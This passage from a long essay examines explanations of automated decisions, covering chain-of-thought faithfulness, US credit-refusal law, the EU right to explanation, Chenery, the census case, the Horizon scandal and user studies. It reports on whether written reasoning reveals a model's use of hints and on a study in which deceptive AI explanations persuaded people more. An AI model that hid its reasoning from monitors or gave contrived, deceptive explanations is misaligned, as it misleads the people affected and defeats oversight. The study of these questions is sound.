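In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested models with hints that were difficult to decode. When a model couldn't use the hint without written reasoning, that reasoning nearly always revealed that it had used the hint. The low disclosure rates for simple hints may therefore be weak evidence about whether written reasoning would reveal long, difficult plans.

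The argument is limited because different models need written reasoning for different tasks, and a more capable model may not need to write out steps that an earlier one did. The text may also be necessary for one part of an answer but leave out the reasoning behind another. In the cosine problem, the model may have needed to write 0.8 before it could multiply, but it did not need to write where the 0.8 had come from.

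### Could another mechanism pass the same test?

Two lenders can make identical decisions on every file and still refuse Ana for different reasons. Tests of language models face the same difficulty. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) suggests asking whether a system that does something less impressive would have got the same result. Wang discusses models that explain why people make their choices. One program could predict a choice accurately and another could write a convincing reason for it, without either identifying what caused the person's choice.

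In the addition experiment, a program that only repeated textbooks would give the schoolbook method for 36 + 59, so the same account from a model is no evidence of self-knowledge, even if the model did carry the 1. Asking a model to report random weights is a better test because a textbook can't contain them. Mentioning a hint is weak evidence of self-knowledge because a model might repeat everything notable in the prompt. To check for this, a researcher could add a second hint that has no effect on the answer and see whether the model leaves it out.

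Interventions rule out more alternative explanations, but not all. Swapping Texas for California counts against pure memorisation. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" shows that some internal state affects whether the model gives an odd or even number. Šekrst and Geld note that this state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, all of which would respond to the steering in the same way. Researchers would need a situation in which these possibilities lead to different answers to tell them apart.

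An account can also be true of the model and false of the world, as with the low risk scores for patients with asthma. Wang points out that a chain of thought may faithfully record how a model predicted a person's choice and still be wrong about why the person made it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found a related gap when language models tuned computer programs. In compiler optimisation, where the model could observe little of what determined the result, its changes succeeded more often than its explanations were right, a difference of 31 percentage points. In a task where it could observe much more, its explanations were right more often than its changes succeeded, a difference of 30 points, though the explanations were equally coherent in both tasks.

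## What do courts and regulators require of an explanation?

If Ana's lender had a language model write its refusal letters, the letters might give fluent reasons that had nothing to do with the refusals. Such letters would break the law in the United States, where credit rules come close to requiring causally sound reasons. Other legal rules require less, and one English rule has helped convict people on a premise that prosecutors did not have to prove.

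### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell consumers the principal reasons for refusing them credit. The requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Act. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), one of its purposes is to prevent discrimination, since having to explain each refusal makes it harder for a lender to hide a forbidden reason.

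The reasons must be true of the lender's own process. Under the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a credit score may cite only "factors actually scored" and must cite every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must tell her so rather than give a more plausible reason, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

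The interpretation also contains a causal test. Some lenders calculate a score first and then have an employee judge the file. Their reasons must come from "the component of the system that the applicant failed". If the applicant passed the score and the employee refused her, the lender must cite what the employee reviewed, even if the score covered the same factors. If she failed the score, the lender can't cite something that only the employee would have looked at. If her score fell in a grey band and the employee then refused her, the reasons must come from both. Ana's lender has two automated checks instead, but the same principle would prevent it from citing her debt ratio, because she never reached that check. A separate provision requires lenders to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic refusal, for example a bankruptcy.

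Regulation B does not require an explanation to be valid. A lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short, even though a refusal does not follow from those three words alone. Yet the regulation rejects "you failed to achieve a qualifying score", which is valid, true and causally sound if the lender refuses everyone below a certain score. As quoted in a post in the bankers' forum thread *Reg B adverse action*, the regulation calls such statements "insufficient" because the reasons must be specific. They resemble the bank's answer that the algorithm output a "no".

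In the US, a lender may refuse an application as incomplete only if it lacks enough information for a credit decision. If it has enough, it can't give a missing document as the reason for refusing. Ana's missing payslip would therefore be a lawful reason if the income she declared doesn't count as enough without a payslip to prove it. If it does count, the law would affect how the lender decides as well as what it writes afterwards, because the lender would have to run the ratio rule to get a reason it could lawfully give. The 45% would then be the actual cause of the refusal.

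### Turning a score into reasons

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from the points. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, which is taken either over applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark or over all applicants. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

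The two can disagree. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant called Dora scores 90.

| | Payment record | Card balances | Time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 30 | 25 | 35 | 90 |
| Average of those at or just above the pass mark | 35 | 40 | 27 | 102 |
| Average of all applicants | 55 | 45 | 26 | 126 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, Dora is 15 points short on card balances and 5 short on her payment record. Compared with the average applicant, she is 20 short on card balances and 25 short on her payment record. The top reason changes from card balances to payment record, although her file and the scorecard are the same. The two methods answer different contrastive questions: why she isn't like someone who barely passed, and why she isn't like the average applicant. The first is more useful to Dora because she needs only 10 more points. She would get the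 loan if she matched the marginal applicants' card balances, but not if she matched only their payment record.

A letter that names both factors avoids most of this problem. But a scorecard may have many more factors, and the CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. Some factors on which she lost points may therefore appear in the letter under one method but not the other.

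Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so no factor has separate points to compare. A lender can use feature attribution instead, but a method such as SHAP can give a zero score to the feature that decided the case. Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review* reports that CFPB examiners found car lenders using scoring models with more than a thousand input variables. It also reports that car lenders had not validated the accuracy of their processes for selecting reasons. Both findings come from the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025).

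A lender that knows the reason for its decision can still misstate it in the letter to the applicant. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, and lenders may be tempted to tick the closest one. The instructions to the forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, forbid this when the listed reason is not the actual one. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant who read the second might get a reference from a finance company, which the lender would ignore.

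### Withdrawn guidance and recent enforcement

The CFPB issued two circulars on these duties as lenders adopted more complex models. The 2022 circular said that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse lenders for giving vague or inaccurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons were inaccurate.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in the same notice, mainly because it no longer wanted to issue guidance, and did not question their content. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, which impose the duty itself.

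The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, in force since 21 July, and none concerns the reasons for a refusal. One removes the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. Accurate reasons may now matter more, because a discrimination claim under the regulation will depend more on why the lender refused someone.

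States can still act against inaccurate reasons. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes an agreement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and the lender Earnest. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. It also alleges that Earnest's models used facts about an applicant's education, including her school's rank and, until 2017, its borrowers' average default rate, that various versions of the menu omitted some of these facts, and that employees whose reason was missing picked another.

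Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model gave no specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into the lending model. Such an employee can find a true, unfavourable fact in the file that most people would accept as a reason, but can only guess whether it affected the score.

Earnest denies the allegations, and the $2.5 million also settles claims of discrimination, so the sum doesn't show what inaccurate reasons alone would cost a lender. The agreement suggests a practical remedy by requiring Earnest to keep data on each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how Earnest used that prediction. Someone would need the last item to check whether the stated reason was the cause.

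Some inaccurate reasons are deliberate. In 2023 the CFPB took action against Citibank over its treatment of credit card applicants whom employees suspected of belonging to an Armenian fraud ring. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* describes internal messages showing that the bank gave these applicants pretextual reasons. Since most files contain some weakness, a pretext may well be true of an applicant's file, so checking the facts alone would not expose it.

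### The European right to an explanation

The main European Union case so far began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave her little information, and what it gave suggested that her credit rating was good.

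In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in the case, C-203/22, that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A detailed description of every step would not be enough, and neither would a complex formula, because most people could not understand it. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

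"Actually applied" requires an explanation that is true of the model. It also seems to exclude a rule the company has but did not use, such as the ratio rule in Ana's case. But the Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a looser standard than Regulation B's. Ana's lender could meet it by telling her that she would have got the loan with a payslip and lower debt payments, without revealing which check stopped her.

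Existing methods probably cannot meet European requirements. Before the Court's judgment, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared the properties of explanation methods with several areas of European and German law in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* They concluded that no current method fully satisfies the law, especially on correctness, meaning agreement with the model. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this agreement. Using several methods may help expose errors, but there is no established way to choose between them when they disagree.

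Fresz and colleagues also show that the legal requirements for an explanation depend on who needs it. A refused applicant wants to challenge the decision, while a company director who relied on a model wants to avoid liability for a bad decision. German courts let directors rely on expert advice if, among other things, they checked that it was plausible, and lawyers debate how to apply this rule to models. A plausibility check compares the advice with what the director already knows, so it may catch a silly recommendation but doesn't require her to learn what produced it.

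Article 86 of the AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect a person and rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's credit. The person can ask for "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR rule at issue in C-203/22, this right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The first phrase refers to causes, because an employee who followed a score would have to give a different answer from one who ignored it. The second phrase is less clear, because the main elements could be the factors that produced the decision or the ones that support it.

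Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 changed the timetable for high-risk systems. Because Article 86 covers only decisions based on those systems, it may do little for someone refused a loan until the rules that define them apply.

### Reasons that come too late

Public agencies must also explain their decisions. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) summarises the American rule that a court may uphold an agency's action only on grounds that the agency relied on when it acted. The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). While a utility company was reorganising, its managers bought shares in it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let those shares count equally with others in the new company, saying that earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not.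 The SEC's lawyers then offered the agency's own experience with reorganisations as a better ground, but the Court would not consider it.

The SEC then reconsidered the matter, reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. A good reason for the outcome had therefore been available from the start, but it could not justify the first order because the SEC had not acted on it.

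*Chenery*'s timing requirement differs from temporal soundness. It is stricter because the ground must appear in the agency's record, so a consideration that actually moved the commissioners cannot support the decision if they left it out. But it is also weaker, because courts usually accept the recorded ground without asking whether it was the real one.

An appeals court may uphold a lower court's correct judgment even if the lower court reached it on the wrong ground, as the *Chenery* opinion acknowledges. A court could not do the same for the SEC's decision about the shares, because Congress had left that decision to the SEC, and a court that upheld it on a new ground would have been making the decision itself.

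### The census question

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a rare case in which the Supreme Court looked beyond the recorded reason for a decision. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided that the 2020 census should ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters, but the record showed a different sequence of events.

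| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | About a week after taking office, Ross began taking steps towards adding the question |
| During 2017 | His staff tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice to request it, and failed |
| Later in 2017 | His staff looked into adding the question without any request, and then approached the Justice Department's civil rights officials |
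| December 2017 | The Department of Justice sent its request, citing the Voting Rights Act |
| March 2018 | Ross announced his decision |

The stated reason is not valid as it stands. A need for data on citizenship doesn't guarantee a census question, and the Census Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead. To derive the decision, we have to add that Ross would choose whatever he thought best met the request, and that he thought a question would. The Court asked whether the choice was reasonable on the evidence, not whether it could be derived in this way, and a majority thought it was reasonable.

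Part of the reason was true, because the Department of Justice had sent the letter and better data might have helped it enforce the Act. An official who checked only whether the request existed would have found it in the file.

The explanation fails the causal test. If the civil rights officials had declined to write, Ross would probably have continued to pursue the question, because his staff had already tried two other offices and considered going ahead without a request. The letter may still have contributed to the decision by giving him a public justification for it, but the need to enforce the Voting Rights Act did not.

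This isn't clear from the official dates, because the request came three months before the announcement. As with the sepsis alerts, one has to look at when the process began, and Ross set out to add the question many months before the request.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". He explained that the law requires agencies to give "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can examine. The Court sent the decision back, and the government soon dropped the question. Roberts allowed agencies to have undisclosed reasons, including political ones, alongside a genuine stated one. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. If he was right about the history, American courts test agencies' explanations for causal soundness only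 when the record makes a mismatch between the stated and actual reasons hard to ignore.

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

British courts accepted a false explanation hundreds of times in the Post Office scandal. From 1999, branches used Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon. When Horizon reported a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the manager. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases connected with the system.

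The inference holds only if Horizon's figure was right and the manager was responsible for the missing money. Suppose a till should contain £8,000. If the manager takes £2,000, Horizon reports a shortfall of £2,000. If she takes nothing, but Horizon records a £2,000 receipt twice, it expects £10,000 and reports the same shortfall. As with the averaged incomes in Robodebt, the figure can't show which of these happened.

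Sometimes the managers saw signs that the software was at fault. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch, recalled that when she followed the helpline's instructions to correct a shortfall of about £2,000, it doubled. Because no cash had moved, the change was evidence that something other than theft could produce a shortfall, but managers had no way to find out the cause on their own.

From 1984, an English statute required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and courts fell back on an older presumption that a machine was in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. The prosecution now has to prove that the computer was reliable only if the defendant produces such evidence.

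The presumption lets a court accept that a machine was working properly without testing whether it was. That is sensible for a traffic light or a wristwatch, whose faults are usually visible. But software can run normally for years while mishandling one kind of transaction. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records containing evidence of such errors, so defendants needed information from the other side before they could question whether the software was working properly.

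In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to properly investigate and disclose problems with the system in cases that depended on Horizon's data. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

Reform of the presumption has been slower. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence from software. When it closed that April, the presumption was still in force. Going back to the 1984 rule might not be enough, because prosecutors could often support the general claim that the computer was working properly with a routine statement from an engineer. A court needs to know whether a specific figure, for a specific branch on a specific day, was right. Known error reports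 and transaction logs would be much better evidence of that.

### Are contestable grounds enough?

Babic and Cohen doubt that popular explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP can supply the actual reasons for a system's output. They compare these methods to a judge's clerk. A prisoner who was refused parole asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was refused because he had not. The clerk has found a pattern but does not know the judge's reasons. If everyone who got parole had also worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the decisions equally well.

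The prisoner may now spend a year studying for a diploma that makes no difference. Babic and Cohen show the same risk with an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to admit students. For applicants with a test score of 175, a simple approximation of the network suggests that average grades of about 3.0 are enough, but the network requires at least 3.4. Babic and Cohen would prefer the school to use a simple model and publish its formula. On their 150 invented applicants, the simple model makes nine mistakes and the network makes six. They think institutions should face this loss of accuracy openly.

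The comparison with the clerk is somewhat unfair, because the clerk can only watch, whereas LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs. A clerk who could do the same would have the judge decide the case again with the prisoner in a different shirt, and would soon find that the shirt didn't matter. The criticism holds better for the law school, where the approximation is wrong about what the network would do. It also holds when the altered inputs produce misleading results, as with the disguised models that Slack and colleagues built.

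A more basic objection is that the law may not need the actual reasons. Babic and Cohen attribute this view to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who discusses a bank that refuses a loan based on the output of a model it can't interpret. In her view, the bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the data, such as a low income, without knowing whether the model relied on it. Another scholar, Mathilde Cohen, similarly argues that in many legal settings a decision can be valid even if the stated reasons are insincere, as long as someone can examine and dispute them.

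Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) have since moved closer to this position in *Justifiability and AI*. They still hold that an explanation must give the reasons that moved the decision-maker, but they now recommend that institutions justify the use of opaque models instead of trying to explain them. They point to appeals courts, which ask whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover the judge's true motives.

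The comparison with appeals works well when someone independent reviews the whole case. An appeals court has the trial record and can reverse the result, whereas a refused borrower usually has only a letter. Hadfield's bank would also break American credit rules if the income it cited had played no part in the refusal. The requirement is justified because a bank that refused people on the basis of race could find a legitimate weakness in nearly every file, and its letters would look the same as an honest bank's.

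Grounds that a person can contest must also be connected to the result. Suppose Ana shows that her lender miscalculated her debts and that her ratio is 38%. If the lender has to stand by the ground it gave, she gets the loan. If it can still refuse her because her payslip was missing, correcting the ratio doesn't help her. *Chenery* offers only partial protection against this, since the SEC lost on its first ground and then refused again on another.

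## Must a good explanation pass all three tests?

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that a good explanation can be false, can depend on who hears it, or can leave out causes. Whether they are right depends on what the hearer wants to do with the explanation. To contest the lender's refusal, Ana needs the reason that produced it. Someone who only wants to guess whether the lender will refuse the next applicant can manage with less.

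### When a false explanation is close enough

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T of an amount n of gas, with a constant R:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law assumes that molecules are points that do not attract one another, which is false of every real gas. It still explains why a sealed tin of air can burst in a fire. Heating the air from 300 to 600 kelvin doubles the pressure, and the size and attraction of real molecules barely change that result.

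Now suppose the tin contains only steam at 100°C and cools to 20°C. The pressure falls by about 98%, because the molecules attract one another and most of the steam turns to water. The law predicts a fall of only about a fifth, so someone who relied on it would not expect the air outside to crush the tin.

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) uses the gas law to defend simplified explanations of AI decisions. It argues that an explanation can safely omit details that don't affect which change would have led to a different outcome. This standard is sensible but harder to apply to a loan model than to a gas, because engineers know from long experience when the gas law fails, and nobody has comparable experience with a new loan model. The searches for counterexamples described earlier found exceptions to nearly all the short explanations of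 one credit model.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez defends *surrogate models*, which are simple models that imitate complicated ones. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong. Páez accepts that surrogates are false but considers them "true enough" if people can use them to predict, repair or improve the original system.

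Rudin's argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce a whole model. "Your payslip was missing" is true, even though it gives very little information about Ana's lender. A simplification can also be made true by adding how often it holds. For example, "the model refuses everyone without a guarantor" may be false when "the model refuses 96% of applicants without a guarantor" is true.

One of Páez's examples is a short list of if-then rules that predicted strokes about as well as some more complex models. Researchers built the list from patient data, so a hospital could use it to make the predictions, and an explanation read from the list would then be exactly true of the model in use. The example therefore supports using simple models more than it supports false explanations of complex ones.

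### What the hearer needs

Páez links dropping the truth requirement to *pragmatic* theories of explanation, such as the one the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published in 1980. In these theories, what counts as an explanation depends on the question and the situation in which someone asks it.

Besold and Uckelman illustrate this with the question "Why is that car red?" In a physics class, the answer might be that the car reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres. In a workshop with an order to repaint red cars blue, it might be that no one has repainted this one yet. A friend who knows the owner prefers other colours might want to hear that the dealer had only red cars left.

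All of these answers could be true of the same car. The example shows that the listener's interests help to choose among true answers, but not that a false answer would be acceptable.

Besold and Uckelman's account allows some falsehood. They require a reason to be relevant to the purpose of the question, to let the hearer act in a more informed way, and to be at least approximately true, though they leave open how much truth is enough. They point to the successive models of the atom in the twentieth century, which explained more and more even though later models replaced earlier ones. They reject the story that thunder is Thor banging his hammer as too far from the truth, although they grant that it could help a believer decide whether to offer a sacrifice.

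These conditions are too weak for Ana's case. The statement that her debt ratio is 45% is relevant to her question, is true, and gives her something to do. If a sacrifice to Thor counts as acting in a more informed way, so does paying off debts before applying again without a payslip. Besold and Uckelman could reply that the ratio is irrelevant if Ana wants to know what stopped her application. That is a good reply, but it makes the causal test part of relevance whenever someone asks for a cause.

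### Predicting with a simpler rule

A false account of a mechanism can be better for prediction than the true one. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner runs on thousands of lines of code, and its owner notices that it turns right whenever it meets a wall. If this always happens, her rule predicts the robot's path as well as the code does and is much easier to use. For her predictions, it doesn't matter that the code contains no such rule and instead steers the robot towards its charging station, which is to the right of every wall it meets.

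The rule may fail if she moves the charging station. She can discover the failure by watching the robot, but she needs the code or some experiments to find out why.

Simple explanations don't always help people predict what a system will do. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues that explained a system's advice using either rules or examples of what would have changed the advice. People who received rules became better at identifying which factor had decided the advice, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations. The examples improved neither skill.

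### Explanations without causes

Some explanations rely on mathematics. Suppose a program has to divide 23 equal jobs evenly among three servers without splitting a job, and reports that it can't. The explanation is that 23 is not divisible by three. If an engineer changes the number of jobs to 24, the program will succeed, so the number of jobs passes the causal test. But nobody can change whether 23 is divisible by three, so the test does not apply to that part of the explanation.

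Besold and Uckelman give an example from pure mathematics. The axiom of choice states that, for any collection of non-empty sets, one can choose a member from each. Zorn's lemma gives a condition under which an ordered collection must have a member with nothing above it. Mathematicians can derive each from the other, and Besold and Uckelman suggest that which one explains the other depends partly on which a person learned first. Changing the flagpole's height showed which way the explanation runs, but no such experiment is possible with a theorem.

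Páez argues that the steps inside a neural network are not causal, because they are mathematical operations rather than physical processes like those in Salmon's theory. The causal test still applies to explanations of models, because researchers can intervene on a network, as they did when they replaced Texas with California. Páez thinks an approach like Woodward's fits these systems more naturally than a physical theory does.

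### Which use needs which test?

The table shows what people need from an explanation for five common purposes.

| Purpose | Must the outcome follow from the reason? | What must be true? | Must the reason have caused this outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Usually | The facts to which one applies the rule | No |
| Contesting | No, since a gap is a ground for objecting | The account of how the decision was made | Yes |
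| Changing one's conduct | The better result must follow from the change | The account of the rules that will apply next time | No |
| Repairing | No | The account of the fault | Yes |
| Assigning responsibility | No | The account of what people and machines did | Yes, alongside the other main causes |

An explanation can support a prediction without identifying the cause. A sailor who sees the barometer drop can expect a storm, although the drop doesn't cause it. She needs a correct reading and a rule that rarely fails. Causes become important if someone tampers with the barometer, because the reading then no longer reliably indicates the weather.

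**Contesting.** *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials. In the paper, an accountable decision must come with its derivation, its hidden assumptions and the conditions that would reverse it. A solver derives the decision from the trial's requirements and the patient's record, so the derivation shows how the system actually reached it.

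An explanation can help a patient contest a decision even if the reason it gives is false or does not support the decision, as long as the system actually used that reason. Suppose a trial excludes people with kidney disease, and the system rejects a patient because her record contains no kidney test and it treats her as having the disease. If her kidneys are healthy, the reason is false, but knowing that the system used it lets her contest the rejection by sending a normal test result. The result would not help if the system had really rejected her because of her age. If the reason did not support the decision, she could object to that too.

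A person who plans to apply again needs to know which changes would get the application approved. Suppose a lender tells a man that he would have got a loan if he had earned 200 more a month. He finds a better-paid job, but the lender refuses him again because he has only just started it. The advice assumed that his income could rise while everything else stayed the same. Good advice has to account for how one change affects another, but it need not identify what caused the last refusal. It also has to suit the person. Cardiff University points out that doubling a down payment may take one applicant a phone call and be impossible for another.

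An explanation can help engineers repair a system without guaranteeing the outcome. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. "The software misclassified the moon" does not guarantee that a car will slow down, since that also depends on its speed and the rest of the program. But it shows engineers where to look, whereas a false or non-causal reason would send them to the wrong part of the system. Buijsman (2026) uses this case in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* and adds that even a correct diagnosis may not make the repair easy. Developers often have to retrain a model with different data, and changing its internal values directly can have unintended effects.

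An explanation used to assign responsibility needs to include the main causes and who could have prevented them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer that blames its self-driving car's crash on a bad road and human error. Both may have contributed, but the manufacturer does not mention that the car braked late. Each stated cause could pass the causal test, and the explanation would still lead people to blame the wrong party. A fuller explanation would include the late braking and identify who designed, tested or approved the brakes.

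### What happens when people cannot tell

People often have to judge an explanation without access to the system or the facts behind it. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how false explanations affect belief. The 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of them also read a reason written by the language model GPT-3. The feedback was deceptive about half the time.

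Some participants rated news headlines and others rated trivia. The main results concern the headlines.

| Effect on belief, in points on the five-point scale | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of a deceptive reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Deceptive reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. They suggest that deceptive reasons may be more novel or emotional. Many people may also have already rated the headlines roughly correctly, which left honest reasons less room to change their minds.

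Danry and colleagues also examined validity. In one example, the reason given for believing that the broadcaster Newsmax planned to expand was that it supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. This reason is invalid because both claims could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand.

People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive reason was invalid than when it was valid. This difference is about as large as the average effect of adding a deceptive reason. People therefore seem to have some ability to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow. But this ability doesn't protect them against a valid argument with a false premise. And when the system wrongly called a true headline false, whether the reason was valid made no statistically significant difference.

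People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected from the deceptive feedback. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's subject believed the headline slightly more after reading a deceptive reason.

The result on validity is less certain than the number of participants suggests. The study used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive reason, so the valid and invalid reasons belonged to different headlines. Among the false headlines, the comparison may be between about seven with valid reasons and seven with invalid ones, and the two groups could have differed in other ways. The analysis also treated all ratings as independent, although each person gave many.

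At least one trivia item was also wrong. The researchers classified "The black box in a plane is black" as true and counted the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange. This error does not affect the results for headlines, but it shows that a plausible explanation can mislead even people who are checking for errors.

### Explanations with no content

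An explanation can also be empty without being false. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose at what age imaginary Americans should claim Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money. All practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One group received no explanations, one received empty explanations and one received informative ones. All three groups then took a test without help.

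The empty explanation for why a person should claim benefits at 70 was that "filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The informative one was that the person would live a long time and should therefore claim later to increase the monthly payments.

| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.52 |

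People who received informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who received empty ones. Compared with people who received no explanation, their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073), but they earned significantly larger bonuses for accurate answers. Yet the two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI system, so a company that only asked users whether they were satisfied would have missed the difference in their errors.

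The empty explanation is true, and it trivially implies that 70 is the best age. The informative one is less valid, because a long life does not by itself make 70 better than 69. People still learned more from the informative one, because it showed which factor mattered and in which direction.

Empty explanations do not always convince people. In this experiment, they left people no more satisfied with the practice than no explanation did. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices, just as real ones did. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), no explanation raised people's reported trust, and adding one to the most accurate classifier lowered it. With a moderately accurate classifier, people's behaviour showed the most trust when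 the explanations were good and the most distrust when they were random. So people can sometimes tell a bad explanation from a good one, but their trust and satisfaction are not reliable evidence that they have.

### Is a flawed explanation better than none?

Martens and colleagues think a poor explanation can do more harm than an unexplained prediction. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend. The explanation lists his unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record as the most important features. A judge takes these for signs of danger and rejects a plea agreement.

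An explanation can also reveal too much. Customers may want to know why a bank flagged a payment, but telling them that round amounts look suspicious helps fraudsters avoid detection. But a lender can also conceal discrimination by choosing which correct explanation to give. It might tell a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, stayed in her job ten years longer and borrowed 100,000 less, without telling her that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

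These cases are invented, so they show how explanations could do harm but not how often they do. Martens and colleagues would keep explanations but want developers to disclose the risks, so that recipients do not have to discover the risks on their own.

Other writers doubt that an accurate system needs to be explainable. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked, and argues that patients suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain.

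Buijsman answers that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people have to decide when to follow it. He cites an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With help from a system that was 86% accurate, they were right only 53.9% of the time, largely because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, recruiters who used a system with 85% accuracy put in less effort and did worse than those whose system had 75% accuracy.

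The evidence that explanations solve this problem is mixed. Buijsman acknowledges that lists of important features and examples of what would have changed the output have brought little or no improvement. He replies that participants in these studies also could not predict the system any better, so the methods had not really explained it. This reply risks making his view impossible to refute, since one could say the same of any explanation that fails to help. He has better support from a few studies in which people were less likely to follow the system when it was wrong if the explanations were designed to make its answers easier to check.

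Buijsman also argues that people are owed explanations for reasons other than accuracy. Without explanations, people can't plan how to get the result they want or challenge the reasoning behind a particular decision. He concedes that current methods usually can't explain an opaque system well enough for this, but he proposes still using such systems in a supporting role for important decisions, so that a person makes the decision and can explain it without referring to the system's output.

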